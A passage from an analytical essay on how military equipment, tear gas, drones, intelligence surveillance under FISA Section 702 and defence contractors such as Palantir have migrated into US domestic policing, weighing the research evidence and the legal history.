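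Since the order of April 2025, LESO has also changed the terms on which police receive equipment. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in the agency's own magazine, describes three of the changes. Since August 2025, police requests have ranked above those of other outside recipients, such as fire departments and foreign militaries, though still below those of American military units. In October, LESO began to hand over most ordinary vehicles immediately instead of after a year. In March 2026, it gave a Michigan sheriff's office full ownership of two guns the office had been borrowing, the first such transfer to a non-federal force. Police hold about 40,000 small arms on loan, and LESO is using Michigan to test a wider transfer.

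### The dispute over crime and police killings

Researchers have argued since 2017 about the effects of giving police military equipment. Simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less cannot settle the question, because a county with rising crime may request more equipment.

Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, tried to isolate variation in equipment transfers that was unrelated to local crime. When the United States spends heavily on its military, more surplus equipment becomes available afterwards, and counties that often receive it get most of the extra. They therefore predicted each county's transfers by multiplying national military spending in the previous year by the share of years from 2006 to 2012 in which the county had received any equipment. They then tested whether higher predicted transfers went with lower crime.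 They estimated that 10 percent more equipment by value meant 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people, or 0.24 percent of the average. Arrests did not rise, so they concluded that the equipment deterred criminals. They found no effect on the number of offenders killed by police.

Bove and Gavrilova also estimate that the 10 percent increase, worth about $5,800 per county, has a social benefit of roughly $112,000. About three-quarters of that benefit comes from preventing roughly one robbery or serious assault a year, so a small error in the estimate would change the total greatly. National military spending took only one value a year over a short period that included a deep recession. Anything else that happened in those years and affected frequent recipients differently could therefore look like an effect of the equipment. Bove and Gavrilova did allow for separate crime trends in each county,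 and the estimate grew. They attribute the effect to deterrence, but it was largest for a residual category that included furniture and plumbing supplies, rather than for weapons or vehicles, and it is hard to see how such supplies would deter crime.

*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017), published in the same journal issue, also used changes in the national supply of equipment, along with differences in the cost to police of obtaining it. Departments pay for transport, so distant ones have less reason to request heavy items. The paper found fewer assaults on officers, fewer citizen complaints, more drug arrests and no increase in deaths of offenders. Its estimates of the effect on crime were larger than Bove and Gavrilova's. The complaints data came from annual reports, which only some departments publish, and complaints may also fall because people are too intimidated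 to make them.

The Justice Department cited both studies in August 2017 to justify lifting Obama's restrictions. Both relied on data that the Pentagon had released in 2014, which two later papers in *Nature Human Behaviour* criticized. Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* explains that the 2014 file recorded what agencies had then, without reliable information about what they had held earlier. Departments return or pass on about one in five weapons and vehicles within five years. If a county borrowed an armoured truck in 2008 and returned it in 2012, a researcher using the file could wrongly conclude that the county had never had one.

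LESO's own figures add to the doubt. The 2014 data list 205 grenade launchers and 11,959 bayonets as transfers since 2006, but LESO stopped issuing grenade launchers in 1999. It also recalled far fewer of either weapon in 2015. Departments may have returned some of the missing bayonets before the recall. The grenade launcher dates can't be those of first issue, and may instead record transfers between departments.

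Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, checked the 2014 file against newer, more detailed audit records and judged the earlier findings not credible. They found no evidence in the newer records that the equipment reduced crime. Tom Clark, one of the team, concludes in LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020) that nobody can justify the programme by saying it will reduce crime. That is fair as a conclusion about the burden of proof, but it does not show that the effect is zero, since an effect as small as the one Bove and Gavrilova reported would be difficult to detect even in good data.

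Lowande (2021), in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, used 3.8 million inventory records to show that older studies had missed most of the variation in what police held. He then treated the 2015 recall of military equipment as an experiment. If the equipment protects the public or the police, departments that lost some of it should have done worse afterwards, but he found no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety. Departments choose whether to ask for equipment, which can bias comparisons between them, but this design avoids that problem because the federal government chose which items to recall. However, the recall was small and took back unusual items, leaving rifles and wheeled armoured vehicles in place, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if police had to return those too.

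In 2017, Casey Delehanty and three co-authors found that counties whose police received more military equipment, measured by value, had more killings by police the following year, after accounting for population, income, drug use and violent crime. They used data on counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the only states for which they had adequate records of police killings. They estimated 0.287 killings a year for a county that received nothing and 0.656, or 129 percent more, for a county that received the most. In Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020), Delehanty reports that another researcher, Edward Lawson, has since confirmed and extended the finding.

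The team knew that departments expecting violence might ask for more equipment, so they also counted the dogs that police shot, because departments don't request military equipment to deal with dogs. They found the same pattern, though with weaker statistical support. This check only partly solves the problem, because a department that breaks down many doors will meet more dogs and may also want more military gear. The 129 percent figure compares the two extremes of the range in a sample of 390 yearly county records. The transfer data came from the 2014 release, and Lowande argues in the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* that flaws in that release undermine claims that the transfers increase violence as well as claims that they reduce crime.

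The evidence that military equipment reduces crime has therefore mostly failed to hold up, and the evidence that it leads to more killings is suggestive at best. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization*, which introduces a newer open database, concludes that researchers still know little about how agencies use the equipment. The direction of the effect matters less for the boomerang claim than for policy, because an armoured truck built for an occupation would still be used on residents even if it lowered the crime rate.

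### SWAT teams

Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, studied SWAT teams, the units most likely to use military weapons and tactics, instead of transfer data. Maryland for a time required every police agency to record each SWAT deployment, which gave Mummolo records of about 8,200 deployments over five years. Police created SWAT teams for emergencies such as snipers and hostage-taking, but 91 percent of the Maryland deployments were to serve search warrants, and less than 5 percent involved a barricaded suspect. Officers forced entry in 68 percent of deployments and fired shots in 1.2 percent. Similarly, 83 percent of deployments in Utah were for drug searches, according to The Appeal's *A new study reveals that police militarization does not keep anyone safe*. Once a department has a SWAT team and its equipment, it evidently uses them for much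 more than emergencies.

Maryland's teams also went more often to Black neighbourhoods. Mummolo found that in three large jurisdictions, a 10 percent rise in the Black share of a postal area was associated with 10.85 percent more deployments, even after he controlled for crime and social conditions. This figure reflects his 2021 correction of a coding error.

Mummolo tested whether SWAT teams make anyone safer by tracking about 9,000 agencies across the country in 2000, 2004 and 2008 and comparing each agency's results with and without a team. Agencies had 6.5 percent more violent crime when they had a team, but when he accounted for each agency's own trend over time, the difference fell to 4.3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. He also found no reliable benefit for officers' safety. With only three observations per agency, the test might miss a modest effect in either direction,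 and because police do not set up teams at random, other factors could influence the results. The study also cannot isolate the effect of military surplus, since departments can buy SWAT equipment commercially.

In a survey experiment with 4,465 people, Mummolo attached different photographs to the same news story. People who saw officers with assault rifles and an armoured vehicle were about two points less supportive of police funding, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw officers in ordinary uniforms. This is relevant to Coyne and Hall's prediction that visible methods meet more resistance at home, but the drop in support was small and far from enough to stop police from using the vehicles.

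### Tear gas

Tear gas went through the same process a century earlier, except that the police had it first. Paris police were using an early form by 1912 to flush out armed criminals, and French soldiers took similar grenades to the front in 1914. The war turned a minor police device into an industry. By 1918 the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service was preparing a stronger compound, CN, but the war ended before American troops could use it.

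The service then faced abolition. Its chief, Amos Fries, saved it partly by promoting tear gas for civilian use, according to the media scholar Anna Feigenbaum's *Tear Gas* (2017). In 1921 an associate of Fries demonstrated the gas on about 200 Philadelphia policemen, who failed to get through the cloud. Former officers of the service went into business selling it. A Senate committee later found that police and employers had bought more than $1.25 million worth of gas between 1933 and 1937, mainly for use in strikes. In 1932, soldiers used tear gas to drive thousands of unemployed veterans of the First World War out of their camps in Washington.

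CS, the tear gas that most police use today, also has a colonial and military history. British government scientists developed it as a weapon in the 1950s, and British forces used it in Cyprus, then a colony. American forces used thousands of tons of it in Vietnam. In May 1969 a National Guard helicopter sprayed it over demonstrators on the Berkeley campus, and that August police fired it into the Bogside, a Catholic district of Derry in Northern Ireland.

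Tear gas passes the first three tests for a strict boomerang if "substantially refined" covers the work on CN and CS. The counterfactual is less certain, because French police had the idea in peacetime and others would probably have copied it eventually. But American police would probably not have had so much of it by the 1930s without the Army's chemists and salesmen.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to use tear gas on enemy soldiers as a method of warfare but lets their police use it on citizens to control riots. One reason for the ban is that an army attacked with an unknown gas might reply with a lethal one. American police used tear gas widely during the protests of 2020, and federal immigration agents used it in Chicago neighbourhoods in the autumn of 2025.

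### Drones over the border and over protests

American forces flew the Predator drone over the Balkans in the 1990s to watch troops and refugees, and from 2001 they used an armed version to kill people in Afghanistan. In 2005 Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began to fly a larger, unarmed model along the Mexican border. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security put the cost at $12,255 per flight hour and found little sign that the aircraft had made the border more secure. CBP adopted the drone because Congress was willing to pay for it, whereas Coyne and Hall's model stresses falling costs.

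CBP soon lent the aircraft to other agencies. In 2011 it helped a North Dakota sheriff arrest members of a farming family after a dispute over stray cattle. In May 2020 it flew a Predator over Minneapolis during the protests after a policeman murdered George Floyd, and in June 2025 it confirmed flying Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The aircraft's path from military to domestic use is easy to document because the military and CBP versions share a manufacturer, an airframe and much of their equipment. CBP is unlikely to have commissioned such an aircraft on its own if the wars had not happened.

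The small drones that many police departments now fly grew mostly out of the consumer market in cameras, batteries and phone parts. Police in countries without foreign wars fly them too, so a common technology explains their use better than the return of military tools from abroad. *University of Calif. Police Departments to Add Drones, Rifles* (2026) reports that police at five campuses received approval in November to buy drones, rifles and other equipment as they prepare for the 2028 Olympics. Wide-area cameras did come out of the war in Iraq, and a private firm brought them to American cities. CBP's Predator drones are unarmed and do not select targets.

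### Counting and recalling equipment

Hardware is easier to control than most other things brought back from a war. An armoured vehicle has a serial number, cannot be copied, and needs fuel and spare parts, and local residents can see it. Because the police had only borrowed their tracked vehicles, LESO could list the 126 it wanted back and check that each was returned, but it could not take back what officers had learned while using them.

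Even so, the controls work only if somebody applies them. In 2013 LESO refused to tell a reporter which agencies had received which weapons, according to Nieman Reports' *The State-by-State Approach to Getting National Data With FOIA*. LESO released the names only after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, when national television showed police in military gear. In 2017 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a law enforcement agency, applied to the programme and received more than 100 controlled items, including night-vision goggles and imitation pipe bombs.

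Police can also buy new equipment at a discount through the Pentagon's 1122 programme. The Obama White House's review of such schemes, quoted in the Center for International Policy's *The 1122 Program* (2024), noted that since 1122 involves no grant or transfer, "there is no compliance to monitor". The ownership transfer that LESO is testing in Michigan similarly reduces oversight of borrowed guns. State officials welcome it because departments no longer have to report when a weapon is damaged or modified, but it also means that LESO can no longer order the weapon back. If the transfer extends to all 40,000 small arms, a future president who wants to repeat the 2015 recall will have to persuade thousands of police departments to give up guns they own.

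## Foreign intelligence systems that collect and search citizens' data

Domestic officials can search intelligence data for citizens' messages without transferring anything that could be counted, as the Pentagon can count the armoured trucks it lends to sheriffs. The law lets agencies collect this data under looser rules than the police have to follow if the purpose is to gather information about foreign powers, people or threats.

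Much of the early record in the United States comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

### Telegrams, watch lists and Army files

In August 1945, Army officers asked three American telegraph companies for peacetime access to foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies agreed anyway, provided that the Attorney General personally promised to protect them from lawsuits. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense told them that President Truman approved. Officials repeated the assurance in 1949 but warned that it could not bind later presidents. The companies apparently never asked again, and the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, continued until 1975.

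The National Security Agency (NSA), which Truman set up in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, inherited SHAMROCK, a programme that collected international telegrams. It was originally meant to obtain the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign targets, but RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the agency access to almost every international telegram they carried, including those of ordinary Americans. Western Union International mostly handed over only the foreign targets' messages, so a narrower programme was evidently possible. In the 1960s NSA began to select telegrams using lists of names that included Americans, without ever telling the companies. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, when the Church Committee was already investigating.

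The lists of names, which NSA called watch lists, grew into a separate programme. In the early 1960s the FBI gave NSA the names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service asked for reports of threats to the president. These requests were occasional and fairly small. On 20 October 1967, the day before a large anti-war march on the Pentagon, the Army's intelligence chief asked NSA for any sign that foreign governments were controlling or influencing "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented.

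That request concerned foreign influence, but in July 1969 NSA gave the programme the codename MINARET and a charter that also covered Americans whose activities might "result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign connection. The charter required staff to hide NSA's role.

About 1,200 Americans were on the civil disturbance list at some point between 1967 and 1973. The FBI supplied about 950 of the names. Those listed ranged from members of radical groups to celebrities and ordinary protesters. NSA also selected messages that only mentioned a listed person, so it picked up the correspondence of many people who were not on any list. It sent other agencies about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, most of them on private matters or publicly known rallies. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control of the protest movements.

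MINARET continued despite that failure. NSA's director, Lew Allen, suspended its reports in August 1973. Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, came across the watch lists while checking whether any agency had wiretapped the defendants in a criminal case. That October, he and the Attorney General told NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality". Allen replied that NSA had collected the Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act", although other agencies had given NSA those Americans' names.

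NSA also kept a watch list for drug cases. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs believed dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in Grand Central Station in New York. The bureau decided it could not legally tap the phones and asked NSA to monitor the international circuits instead. This exposed calls from cities across the country, since most calls to South America went through New York. The bureau also gave NSA the names of 450 Americans. The CIA helped for a few months, until its general counsel concluded that this was law enforcement, which the agency's charter forbids. NSA stopped in June 1973.

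The drug list is unusually good evidence for the counterfactual test of a boomerang, because a domestic agency turned to the foreign system when it thought it could not legally do the job itself.

The Army's files on civilians came from a programme called CONUS Intel (CONUS is the military abbreviation for the continental United States). Army intelligence units at home had mainly run security checks on soldiers and contractors and looked for foreign spies around bases. The programme widened in the mid-1960s, especially after the Newark and Detroit riots of 1967, when commanders wanted to know where the president might send troops next. Agents first reported on possible riots, but soon covered almost any organised protest. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain who exposed the programme in January 1970, put the number of plainclothes agents at about 1,500. Besides its files on some 100,000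 civilians, the Army had files on about as many organisations, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*.

A Senate Judiciary Committee study found separate computerised files on incidents and people, and more files at the headquarters of the regional armies. Several offices therefore held overlapping records, so destroying one set might leave others intact. In March 1971, after Pyle's article and Senate hearings, the Pentagon largely banned collecting information on civilians with no connection to the military. The next year, in *Laird v. Tatum*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that people who felt deterred from protesting by the Army's surveillance could not sue, because they had not shown a specific enough injury.

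### The 1978 law and its gaps

In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap a domestic group, even for national security. It did not decide whether warrants were also required to wiretap foreign powers and their agents, so the need for a warrant could still depend on whether officials claimed a foreign link.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that to wiretap someone for intelligence, the government generally has to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question. The court has eleven federal judges, who usually hear only the government's side. The judges may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely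 because of activities that the First Amendment protects. Few of the people on the civil disturbance watch list could have been targets under this standard.

FISA applied mainly to surveillance inside the United States and left most collection abroad to the president. Ronald Reagan set the rules for collection abroad in Executive Order 12333 in 1981, which is still in force with amendments. The division made more sense when foreigners' calls travelled over foreign networks. By 2001 many foreigners used American email services, so the NSA could need a court order to collect a message in California that it could have collected abroad without one.

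After the attacks of September 2001, Congress lowered the "wall" between intelligence and prosecution, and President George W. Bush secretly authorised NSA to collect messages and phone records without FISA orders. The surveillance court later oversaw both kinds of collection. It authorised the collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that nearly every American's call records were relevant, since NSA might need any of them to trace a terrorist's contacts. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

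To search the phone records, an NSA analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was tied to a foreign terrorist group. The analyst could then look up everyone who had been in contact with that number, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If each person calls 40 others, a search would reach about 64,000 people. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The next year the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorised it, and a month later Congress passed a law that left the records with the phone companies. The NSA gave up the replacement system in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to, and the legal authority expired in 2020.

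Message collection lasted longer. Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress enacted in 2008, the surveillance court approves categories and procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose the individual targets.

### One message, from a foreign target to a domestic case

Suppose a student in Ohio emails a journalist in Istanbul to ask about a demonstration. An NSA analyst is already interested in the journalist, who talks to Turkish officials. To make him a target, the analyst must reasonably believe that he is not an American, that he is outside the United States, and that he is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence in a category the court has approved. The journalist doesn't have to be suspected of anything. The analyst records the reasons and enters the journalist's email address for collection. Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards, but no judge does.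 The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 such targets in 2025.

The journalist's email provider, an American company, must now hand over his messages, including the one from Ohio. This is called incidental collection, which means that a citizen's communications are gathered while the official target is a foreigner. Collection counts as incidental however many citizens' messages it takes in. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* says the NSA has always refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects this way. The agency presumably knows less about this number than about its targets, but without even a rough figure Congress cannot tell how large the domestic side of the programme is.

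NSA stores the email under minimisation rules, which limit how long agencies may keep Americans' data, who may see it and when they must hide names. Agencies can usually keep a message for five years, or longer if someone decides it has intelligence value. If NSA writes a report about the journalist, the student will normally appear as "a US person", and another agency that wants her name has to ask for it. In 2025, NSA revealed the identities of 24,487 people and companies on request, nearly twice as many as in 2024, though ODNI attributes the rise to a single report on foreign cyberattacks.

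The FBI may never receive the student's email, because it gets data only on targets relevant to one of its own full national security investigations. In 2025, that was roughly 10,600 targets, or 3.02 percent of the total. If the journalist is one of them, the email also goes into an FBI database.

Months later, an FBI agent receives a tip about the student and types her email address into the database. This is a US-person query, a search of intelligence data already collected, using an American's identifier. Since 2024, agents have had to choose to include Section 702 data, write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The agent does not need a warrant for it, but would need one to get the same email from the student's own provider for a criminal case.

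ODNI argues that a query collects nothing new and can protect people, for example by showing that someone with a similar name to a terrorist is a different person. Both points are true, but its argument works only if the government may use an email it lawfully collected to learn about the journalist to learn about the student as well. Courts disagree about that. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom agents arrested in 2011 on his way to join a militant group, learned only after pleading guilty that part of the evidence came from Section 702. An appeals court held in 2019 that the incidental collection was lawful but that searching the results might need its own justification. In December 2024 a district judge ruled that some of the searches in his case had required a warrant. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

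If the student's email turns up something suspicious, the FBI can open an investigation, use the email to help obtain a warrant or pass it to prosecutors. Prosecutors who intend to use it in court must tell her. The government gave such notices in six criminal proceedings in 2025 and two in 2024, including notices about other kinds of FISA surveillance. Those figures probably exclude cases in which an intercepted message only supplied a lead. But ODNI reports that the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans on the basis of Section 702 data in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The data seems to enter domestic cases almost entirely through investigations of terrorism, spying and other national security matters, so its use at home depends heavily on what officials include in those categories.

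In 2024 Congress added international trafficking in fentanyl, cocaine and other drugs behind overdose deaths to the legal definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court rejected the first application to use Section 702 for this purpose in February 2025 because the procedures did not protect Americans' information well enough. It approved an amended application in April. Only the NSA and the CIA may receive the raw data collected under this approval. Both agencies had stopped their drug monitoring in 1973 because it looked like police work, and the main change since then is in the legal definition of foreign intelligence.

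### Bulk collection under Executive Order 12333

If NSA had copied the student's email from a cable outside the United States, Section 702 might not have applied. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk, without first choosing a target. Snowden's documents revealed that NSA recorded practically every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Calls from people in Miami to relatives there were recorded too. The CIA has also collected financial records in bulk, including some belonging to Americans.

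The order's privacy rules are similar to those for Section 702, with time limits, hidden names and restrictions on searches. But each agency's rules come from the executive branch alone, and no court reviews them. Just Security notes that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for Americans beyond a general requirement to have a valid purpose. The government almost certainly collects more data under the order than under Section 702, though no official figures confirm this. Most of the evidence about US-person queries therefore comes from Section 702, the more closely supervised system, and nobody outside the government can say whether the order's system is better or worse.

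### The FBI's searches for protesters and donors

In a 2022 opinion, the surveillance court called the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020, without any specific reason to connect them with terrorism. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently linked to any such effort.

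In both MINARET and the protest searches, officials used a foreign collection to check on people in a domestic movement. But under MINARET, from 1967, several agencies agreed to collect activists' messages by name and to conceal the practice. In 2020, as far as the court's opinions show, individual employees ran careless or improper searches on data that NSA had collected for other reasons, and Justice Department auditors caught them. The FBI said that many of its staff had misunderstood the standard, and its systems made mistakes easy by including Section 702 data in searches by default.

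The FBI changed that default in 2021 and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The 2024 act that renewed Section 702 wrote these and other reforms into law. The Justice Department must now audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet its duties in litigation or to prevent death or serious injury.

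The number of searches has collapsed. By the current counting method, the FBI ran nearly 3 million US-person queries in 2021, about 1.9 million of which concerned possible victims of a single Russian hacking campaign. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 for 2022. The later figures, along with those for the other agencies, come from ODNI:

| Year | FBI US-person queries | US-person search terms at NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | Foreign targets |
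|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. Its figure overstates the number of Americans involved, because one person may have several email addresses and phone numbers. A batch of 50 searches also counts as 50 US-person queries if any one of them concerns an American. The figure can also leave out searches that the FBI's systems don't log as queries. In 2024 the Justice Department learned of a filter in one system that let users pick out particular people's communications without recording a query.

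FBI searches on Americans rose 34 percent in 2025, an increase ODNI calls slight. The FBI reported the new total to Congress in a letter without explaining it, and a spokesperson declined to comment, according to The Record's *New data shows increase FBI searches on Americans*. The 2025 figure was still 94 percent below the 2022 total. Over the same period, the foreign intelligence agencies came to use more search terms tied to Americans than the FBI did, and the number of targets kept growing. More targets probably mean that more of Americans' messages are stored, even if fewer agents search for them.

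Compliance seems to have improved as well. After the 2021 changes, Justice Department auditors found that more than 98 percent of the FBI searches they checked met the standard. In October 2025 the department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had stopped. This is strong evidence that rules can work when a system logs each search and someone outside the team reads the logs. But the reviewers work for the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and they can only judge the reasons agents write down.

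### What defenders can show

The government estimates that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the programme contributes to 77 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on Iran and about 90 percent of its technical reporting on cyber threats. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing the programme would put American forces at greater risk. These claims make it hard to call Section 702 useless, as one reasonably could the Section 215 phone records programme, but they do not show how much of this information the agencies could have got in other ways.

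The best-known success of Section 702 surveillance was stopping a plan to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, emailed an address in Pakistan that the NSA was monitoring under that law and asked for urgent advice about mixing explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified him and broke up the plan. Critics reply that the address was already known to be connected to al-Qaeda, so a judge would probably have approved a traditional order to monitor it.

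Zazi's case supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is little evidence for or against US-person queries, because NSA found his email by reading the Pakistani target's correspondence, without searching for Zazi. The political argument often confuses the two powers, since defenders tend to cite the value of the whole programme when opponents ask for a warrant for searches. In 2023 the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme was valuable but that the government had offered little to justify the searches for Americans.

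The strongest argument for the searches is that they can help protect victims. If foreign hackers discuss an American hospital, the FBI may need to search for the hospital's name quickly to warn it, and it could not show probable cause that the hospital had done anything wrong. But the FBI estimates that in 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person or organisation concerned, and 3,934 for people or organisations it was investigating. A warrant requirement with exceptions for victims and emergencies would let many of the most defensible searches continue without a warrant, although it might slow the early stages of an investigation, when agents do not yet have enough evidence to get one.

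In a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) article, a defender of the programme complains that this year's reform bills repackage proposals that Congress rejected in 2024. That is accurate, but the House rejected the warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

### How a domestic group can acquire a foreign link

Officials who want to investigate a domestic movement as a national security threat have more tools if they can connect it to a foreign group. American law has no procedure for banning a domestic terrorist organisation, but the Secretary of State can designate a foreign one. Anyone in the United States who then knowingly gives it money, training or other "material support" faces up to 20 years in prison.

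Donald Trump's administration used this power widely in 2025. In February it designated several drug cartels and Tren de Aragua, the gang named in the Chicago raid. In September Trump declared antifa, a loose far-left movement, a domestic terrorist organisation, which had little legal effect by itself. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. In it he ordered the FBI's joint terrorism task forces to investigate the networks behind political violence and their funders, and listed "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the views he associated with such violence. He also ordered them to investigate Americans with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks" who broke the law in supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism.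 In November the State Department designated four far-left groups in Germany, Italy and Greece as foreign terrorist organisations.

Together, these steps can bring an American activist within reach of foreign surveillance even though no one is allowed to target her directly. Suppose she emails a member of the German group about a conference. He is abroad, is not an American and belongs to a designated terrorist organisation, so he is an obvious target under the court's terrorism category. The NSA collects her email incidentally. An FBI agent who wants to search for her name can cite her contact with a terrorist group as a reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. If the search shows that she sent the group money, the agent may have found a serious crime that did not exist before the designation.

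Some legal limits remain. A State Department designation does not make an American a foreign agent under FISA, and the FBI would need a judge to find probable cause before wiretapping her under the 1978 rules. Violent groups sometimes have foreign backers, and investigators would be negligent if they never looked for them. The worry is that very little contact may be enough to justify a search. The published counts don't show how often this happens, because ODNI does not break the searches down by group or type of threat.

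The Army's 1967 request also began as a question about foreign influence on protesters. Agencies responded by collecting more of the protesters' messages for six years, despite the lack of evidence. The 2024 rules would make that harder to repeat under Section 702, because agents must now write down a specific reason for each search. But a presidential memorandum can change which reasons supervisors find convincing without changing the rules.

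Many immigrants lack even these protections. FISA defines a "US person" as a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, which excludes someone living in Chicago on a temporary visa or without papers. Agencies cannot target such a person under Section 702 while he is in the country, but they can search for him in data they have already collected, without following the extra rules for US persons. The table above does not include these searches.

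### Renewal after the June 2026 lapse

Section 702 has never been permanent, and the 2024 act extended it only until April 2026. Congress then agreed on a short extension, but Democratic support collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026.

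Collection has continued anyway, because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year authorisation in March, which ends on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, under the same rules and court supervision. Companies must still hand over messages.

Since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the argument over Section 702 has been about timing as much as privacy. The new members are likely to demand more restrictions, so the law's supporters in both parties want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden,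 a Democrat who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill to restore Section 702. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), they also asked Congress to require warrants and to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from commercial brokers. By early December Congress had not restored the law or publicly settled whether the defence bill would do so.

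If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages it wants from an American company. It had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702, so most of the present collection would have to stop or continue by other means. On 6 June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could not easily force American companies to cooperate. It would also lack the annual court review and the limits on FBI searches, which Congress applied only to Section 702.

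## Companies that supply both armies and police

An agency that cannot force a company to cooperate can often pay one instead. When an army or spy agency pays a company to develop a product, that product may later reach the police. If it is general enough, the company can sell it to other customers with few changes and at little extra cost to itself. A police department can then buy a finished system that it could seldom have afforded to develop.

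A police department that buys a finished surveillance system also skips the stage at which somebody might have set limits. A city that builds its own system has to decide what it will record, how long to keep the records and who may search them, and a council usually has to approve the money. A department that buys one may see only a demonstration and a price. No official has to decide that a military tool should go to the police, as the Pentagon does when it gives away an MRAP, because the company's sales staff approach the police directly.

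In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Sam Biddle observes that capabilities once associated with the NSA or the CIA are now for sale. But not every surveillance company began with a military customer. Flock, whose cameras read licence plates for many American police departments, first sold them to neighbourhood associations, so its police sales are not an example of a tool built for foreign enemies being used at home.

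### Palantir, from the CIA to immigration enforcement

Peter Thiel and several colleagues founded Palantir in 2003. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, where analysts used software to spot fraud, and he thought a similar approach could find terrorists. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, invested about $2 million, and for about three years the CIA was Palantir's only customer. Palantir's engineers watched CIA analysts use the software and kept revising it. American troops later used it in Iraq and Afghanistan to find the networks behind roadside bombs.

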